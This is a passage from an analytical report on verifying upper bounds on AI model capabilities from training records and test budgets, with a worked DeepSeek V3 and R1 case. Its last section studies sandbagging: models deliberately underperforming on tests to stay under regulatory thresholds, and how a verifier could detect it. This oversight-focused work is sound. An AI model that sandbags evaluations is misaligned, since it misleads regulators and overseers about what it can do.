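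At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, matching a model with 1,000 times the training compute would take about 16,000 times as many tokens, close to Ord's figure. But he doubts that anyone could close so large a gap this way. In every half-year he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ord also acknowledges these plateaus, and thinks governments should adjust compute thresholds instead of abandoning them. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to use long reasoning.

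How well inference compute substitutes for training compute varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a test of customer-service conversations, the smaller one gained more. On the hardest tasks, extra tokens seem to be a poor substitute for training, which is somewhat reassuring for a verifier who relies on training records.

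### Larger test budgets

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports how agents' scores changed as it raised the limit on tokens. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Agents solved around 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

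AISI also measured time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A verifier who tested only with the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

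These results differ from Ruiloba Portilla's partly because the tasks are different. Much of his data comes from exam-style questions, where more thinking soon stops helping. An agent that can run code or try out an exploit gets feedback from each attempt and can keep improving. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice without such feedback, every model AISI tested reached a plateau within its usual budget. For skills such as hacking, a verifier should not assume that performance has reached a plateau unless tests show that it has.

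Developers can also train the gains from inference compute into a new model. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves. Without search its rating was 3,055, the level of a professional player. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the cycle will work for language models. If it does, a company could greatly improve its internal models without outsiders noticing. A verifier with the post-training logs, however, would see large amounts of text from one model in the training data of the next.

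### Tools, restricted assets and other gains outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, classifies the gains that do not come from the model itself.

| Gain | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More computation at the time of use | A technique for combining many answers let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match OpenAI's o3-mini |
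| Systems | Scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose | Google's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw |
| Assets | Data, expertise or equipment that few people have | A government's list of undisclosed software flaws |
| Embodiment | Sensors and a body | A language model that controls a robot |
| Continual learning | Changes to the model during use | A model that keeps learning from its users |
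| Diffusion | Many copies interacting | Failures that spread between agents in financial markets |

Goemans and colleagues treat the last three mainly as future concerns. Continual learning would be especially hard for this procedure to handle, because the training records would no longer match the model as soon as it was deployed.

Systems gains are a problem because many people can produce them. A scaffold costs little to build, and once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it. The developer cannot try every combination before release, and the verifier can try even fewer.

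Gains from special assets, such as classified data, are harder to estimate because neither the developer nor the verifier can test a model with data they do not have. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest case in the cited paper is a model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text. In mathematics, the data alone was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute, and the gain exceeded 2,000-fold only when the model also took a majority vote among many answers. Gains from such assets are easier to assign to particular actors because few groups hold them. A verifier therefore has to account for them when the concern is governments, but not when it is amateurs.

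The verifier could keep the allowance finite by asking, as Goemans and colleagues propose, what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit. The actor might be a small criminal group with $10,000 and three months, or an intelligence agency with a large budget and its own data.

### Setting the allowance

The verifier should first check which gains its bound already includes. The boundaries in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describe models after post-training, so they already include the gains those models' developers achieved. The allowance has to cover only what the new model or its users may add, such as more reinforcement learning, better tools or a larger token budget.

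Suppose the comparison models had no reasoning training and testers gave them 100,000 tokens per task. The new model was pretrained with 10^24 FLOP and had reasoning training, and the actor can afford 10 million tokens per task and a good scaffold. The verifier counts only the half of the reasoning gain that comes from training, a factor of 3.2, because the token budget covers the other half. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, 100 times the tokens are worth a factor of 27 in training compute. For tools, the verifier uses a factor of 5, which most of the improvements in Davidson and colleagues' survey exceeded. The last column uses the invented boundary from the discussion of other developers' models.

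| Gain added | Factor | Effective compute (FLOP) | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 10^24 | 32% |
| Reasoning training | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 41% |
| 100 times the tokens | 27 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 77% |
| Tools | 5 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 83% |

The allowance raises the bound from 32% to 83%, and very few models would be cleared with a bound that high. Multiplying the factors also gives only a rough guess. Davidson and colleagues note that nobody knows how large such gains are when combined, or how they change as models grow. The invented curve can't go above 85%, but a model with tools might exceed that.

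Better comparison models would shrink the allowance more than better arithmetic would. The verifier could test open models that have had reasoning training, using the same scaffold and 10 million tokens per task, and fit the boundary to those results. The measured curve would then include most of the gains that the allowance now covers. Each test would cost more, but the developer of the inspected model would not need to cooperate. The allowance would then have to cover only the remaining differences, mainly the amount of reinforcement learning, which the verifier can read from the logs.

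Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", under which protective measures begin below the level of capability considered dangerous. This has the same effect as adding an allowance to the estimate, but a regulator may find the buffer easier to write into a rule.

### Why the allowance expires

A model's pretraining compute and loss never change, but the allowance starts to go out of date as soon as the verifier sets it, because developers keep finding new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies often discover improvements equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and once in a while by 10. Some of these work only in pretraining, but anyone with the weights can apply a new post-training method to an old model.

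Inference also gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from newer models that need fewer operations, so the cost of running any one model falls more slowly. If it fell tenfold in a year, the criminal group's $10,000 would buy ten times as many tokens, which would be equivalent to about another fivefold increase in training compute.

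The comparison models also become outdated as algorithms improve. The highest of the common estimates of algorithmic progress, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every two months. At that rate, a boundary fitted six months ago would understate a new model's effective compute by a factor of nearly 8.

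The verifier should therefore give each allowance an expiry date and name the events that would end it sooner, such as a published scaffold that clearly beats the one the verifier tested, a large fall in prices, or more reinforcement learning. If the model is available only through its developer's servers, the verifier can reassess it on that date and the developer can restrict access. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, so the allowance must cover the improvements that people will make for as long as the model remains worth using.

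## A worked case: from records to a bound

DeepSeek published the training records of V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1-Zero and R1, two reasoning models built on V3's pretrained model, so anyone can set a bound from the December records and check it against the January scores. The case is easier than most because the weights are public and the records are unusually complete. But the training figures are DeepSeek's own, and no outsider appears to have re-run any part of the training to confirm them.

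### What the December records contained

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also gives V3's loss, in bits per byte, on the Pile, a public collection of text, and compares it with the losses of two other pretrained models whose compute is known.

| Pretrained model | Training compute (FLOP) | Bits per byte on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.548 |
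| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.542 |

V3 predicted this text almost as well as a Llama model that took more than 11 times as much compute. A verifier might therefore estimate from the loss that V3's effective compute was about 3 × 10^25 in Llama's terms. But the Qwen model used more than twice V3's compute and had a much worse loss, which is a reason for caution. Differences in training data could explain much of the gap, and so could test text leaking into the training data, since the Pile is public.

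The data and post-training records contained two more warnings. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and programming in the pretraining data, which is a reason to raise the limit for those skills. It had also fine-tuned V3 on solutions written by an internal version of R1. Such data had raised an older model, V2.5, from 74.6% to 83.2% on the MATH-500 mathematics test and made its average answer about twice as long. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours, but it gave V3 some of the ability that the R1 model had gained in a much longer run.

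### Reading the limits

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* gives numbers for its 98% boundaries only at 10^24 FLOP and shows the rest of each curve in a chart. To estimate a boundary at V3's compute, the verifier has to assume a slope. It could use the slope from Epoch AI's fit to earlier GPT models, in which about nine times the compute raises the GPQA Diamond score from 48% to 77%.

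The calculation is simplest in odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Going from 48% to 77% multiplies the odds by 3.6, so ten times the compute would multiply them by about 3.9. The published boundary for science is 42.4%, or odds of 0.74. V3 had 3.3 times the compute, which doubles the odds to 1.48, a score of 60%. A further 10x in compute, to allow for reasoning training and longer answers, raises the odds to 5.7, a score of 85%.

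The table applies the same slope to the other tests, for which there is less reason to trust it.

| Subject | Boundary at 10^24 | At V3's compute | With a 10x allowance | V3's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 42% | 60% | 85% | 59.1% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 54% | 70% | 90% | 90.2% |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 56% | 72% | 91% | 75.9% |

V3 was above two of the three limits with no allowance, and just under the third. If the verifier had used the effective compute suggested by the loss, the limits would have been within a point of those in the 10x column. V3 would then have been clearly below two of them and level with the one for mathematics.

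The comparison is only illustrative, because the tests differ:

- The boundary for mathematics covers only the hardest of five levels of problems. DeepSeek reported MATH-500, which mixes all five and is therefore easier.
- The boundary for science covers a wider set of GPQA questions. DeepSeek used the 198 in the Diamond subset, where a half-point difference means nothing.
- On MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard ranks the listed answers by probability, while DeepSeek let the finished model write out its reasoning. The pretrained V3, which DeepSeek scored by probability, got 64.4%, well under the limit of 72%.

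The boundaries also pool results up to March 2025, so a verifier in December 2024 would have had slightly older and probably lower ones.

### What happened in January

R1-Zero started from the pretrained V3, before V3 was fine-tuned. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems, rewarding correct answers and use of a set format. R1 went through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning readable. The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported for all three models.

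| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

In science, both new models scored above the December limit of 60%, by 12 and 16 points, but below the 85% limit that included the allowance. On MMLU-Pro, R1 also scored above the limit without an allowance and below the limit with one.

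In mathematics, both models exceeded even the limit of 90%. MATH-500 is the easier test, which might explain this, so the result does not settle the question. AIME is clearer evidence, although it has no published boundary. With the 10x allowance, V3's compute is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B took. DeepSeek measured Llama at 23.3% on AIME, and R1 scored 79.8%. Llama's result is one score, not a 98% limit, but a verifier who had expected V3 with the allowance to perform about as well as Llama would have underestimated R1 by 56 points.

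The same allowance cannot be used for every subject, because the gains differ widely when converted into compute with the same assumed slope. From V3 to R1, the gain in science was equivalent to 2.6 times the compute, while the gain on AIME was equivalent to about 22 times. R1-Zero's gain on AIME looks even larger. Reinforcement learning raised the score from the pretrained model's 15.6% to 77.9%, which is equivalent to about 150 times the compute. V3 started higher, at 39.2%, partly because of the solutions it had copied from R1.

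Longer answers account for some of these gains. In its tests, DeepSeek limited V3 to 8,192 tokens per answer. During training, R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer before step 8,200 and up to 65,536 from then on. Its scores and the length of its answers both jumped at that step. This may explain why *DeepSeek-R1* now gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 77.9%, while *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, reports 71.0%. Epoch AI also gives 71% and dates that score to about 8,000 steps, just before the jump.

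DeepSeek had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, because each attempt takes too long to evaluate. Software engineering scores rose much less. R1-Zero was much worse than V3 at following instructions, because it had skipped the fine-tuning that V3 received. A verifier who had read the list of training tasks could have predicted roughly where the large gains would be.

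The AIME result should not have surprised a careful verifier either. OpenAI had published results for o1 in September 2024, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* describes R1-Zero's 71.0% as comparable to them. So by December, one company had already shown that reasoning training could produce such results in mathematics. OpenAI kept o1's compute secret, so a verifier could not place o1 on a curve, but its score was reason enough not to state a low limit for any strong pretrained model.

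### How large the reinforcement learning run was

Estimates of the compute used to train R1-Zero differ. Khatri and colleagues put the run at 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of V3's pretraining. Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth of pretraining compute but doesn't show how it reached that figure.

DeepSeek's figures support the lower number. It used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, which is 101,000 GPU hours, or 3.8% of the 2.664 million that pretraining took. The higher estimate, one-fifth of V3's pretraining compute, is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach that total in those hours, each chip would have had to sustain about 1,800 trillion operations per second. That is more than five times the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining and 91% of the chip's peak in 8-bit arithmetic. Chips usually run more slowly when a model is generating text, so the higher estimate is not credible if the hours are right.

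The run's settings allow a second check. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, that is 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.9% of pretraining. The formula leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute in texts this long, but attention would have to multiply the total more than tenfold for it to reach one-fifth of pretraining.

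A verifier should therefore record the run as about 4% of pretraining in GPU hours, and probably less in operations. At V3's pretraining speed, the hours would amount to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's proposed treaty allows 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Epoch AI's estimate would put R1-Zero far above that limit, but the hours and settings put it near the limit and possibly below it. Making R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips, plus about 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data, which brings the total for both models to about 5.5% of pretraining hours.

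### A statement the verifier could sign

The December evidence would have supported a statement about science questions like this one:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-V3 as published in December 2024, and any model trained further from it |
| Basis | Declared pretraining compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with an allowance of 10x for reasoning training and longer answers |
| Task | GPQA Diamond, with one answer to each question, averaged over 16 runs |
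| Score limit | 85% |
| Confidence | Nominally 98%, for models like those on the public leaderboard. We have not measured the failure rate for leading developers' models, and we assumed the slope of the curve above 10^24 FLOP. |
| Inference budget | Up to 32,768 tokens per answer, with no search or other tools and no voting among answers |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2025 |
| Void if | Further training takes more than 10% of V3's pretraining GPU hours, or uses the outputs of a model not built on V3. Also void if the training records prove false or incomplete, or if another model with no more pretraining compute exceeds 85% under the same conditions. |
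| Not covered | Competition mathematics, programming, hacking, and any task with tools |

The inference budget has to rule out voting because voting can change the result a great deal. When DeepSeek sampled several answers to each AIME question and took the most common one, R1-Zero's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

The 10% condition is there because the evidence for the allowance comes largely from models such as o1, whose reasoning training was probably below that share. The allowance has little support above 10%. R1-Zero and R1 both met the condition, so the statement would have covered them, and both scored below 85%.

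Six months is a judgement, but the January results suggest that a much longer period would have been unwise. On the assumed slope, R1-Zero's 75.8% left a margin equivalent to 2.8 times the compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, that margin lasts about seven months. Expiry would have meant that readers should no longer rely on the statement, but it would not have reduced any danger, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

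The last row excludes most of the skills a government would worry about. In December the verifier had good evidence that no useful limit was available for competition mathematics, and it had no published boundary for hacking. A signed limit on science questions covers neither skill, and a regulator should not treat it as a general certificate of safety.

### When records and tests disagree

A verifier who has both a forecast and a test result can use each to look for errors in the other. The forecast has to be a point forecast or a lower limit. Most models score well below a 98% upper bound, so a score far below one is not suspicious.

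| Test result | Possible explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the forecast | Sandbagging | Fine-tune the model on the task and test it again |
| | Weak elicitation | Change the prompt, allow more tokens, and ask what format the developer uses |
| | Bad forecast | See whether similar models miss their forecasts in the same direction |
| Far above the forecast | Missing records | Recount the chips and look for undeclared training |
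| | New method | Compare the run settings and post-training logs with those of older models |
| | Leaked answers | Test the model on new questions |

Weak elicitation of R1 could easily look like sandbagging. Testers often put a few worked examples in the prompt because examples help most pretrained models. DeepSeek found that such examples consistently made R1 perform worse, and recommends stating the problem directly. A tester who included examples, or who kept V3's limit of 8,192 tokens, could have recorded a low score without any sandbagging by R1. R1-Zero's 46.6% on instruction-following would also have looked suspicious next to V3's 86.1%, but the training log shows that R1-Zero never had V3's fine-tuning.

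V3 scored above the forecast. On AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, it beat both Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B with less compute than either. Undeclared training could explain this, but so could two factors in the records, a pretraining loss close to Llama's and fine-tuning data from R1. The low loss is not conclusive, since a longer secret pretraining run would also lower it. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to re-run segments of the training or account for DeepSeek's other chips.

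The value of the comparison depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. Suppose that forecasts for honest models have a standard error of 8 points, roughly the typical error of the best method that Pimpale and colleagues tested, and that the verifier investigates any model scoring at least 16 points below its forecast. The verifier would then investigate about 2.3% of honest models by chance. If one model in twenty sandbags and this lowers its score by 20 points, the verifier catches 69% of the sandbaggers, and about 62% of flagged models are sandbagging. If sandbagging lowers a model's score by only 8 points, the verifier catches 16% of the sandbaggers, and only about 27% of flagged models are sandbagging. Weak elicitation would lower all of these figures. A developer who wanted to keep a model just under a legal threshold might need to hide only a few points.

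No study or system card appears to have tested how reliable such a comparison is as a check for sandbagging. The experiment would be fairly simple with open models. One team would train some of them to underperform, as the red team did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and mix them with honest ones. A second team would use the training records and test scores to try to identify the underperforming models. These records would have to omit the training that taught the models to underperform, because a developer trying to deceive a verifier would omit it too.
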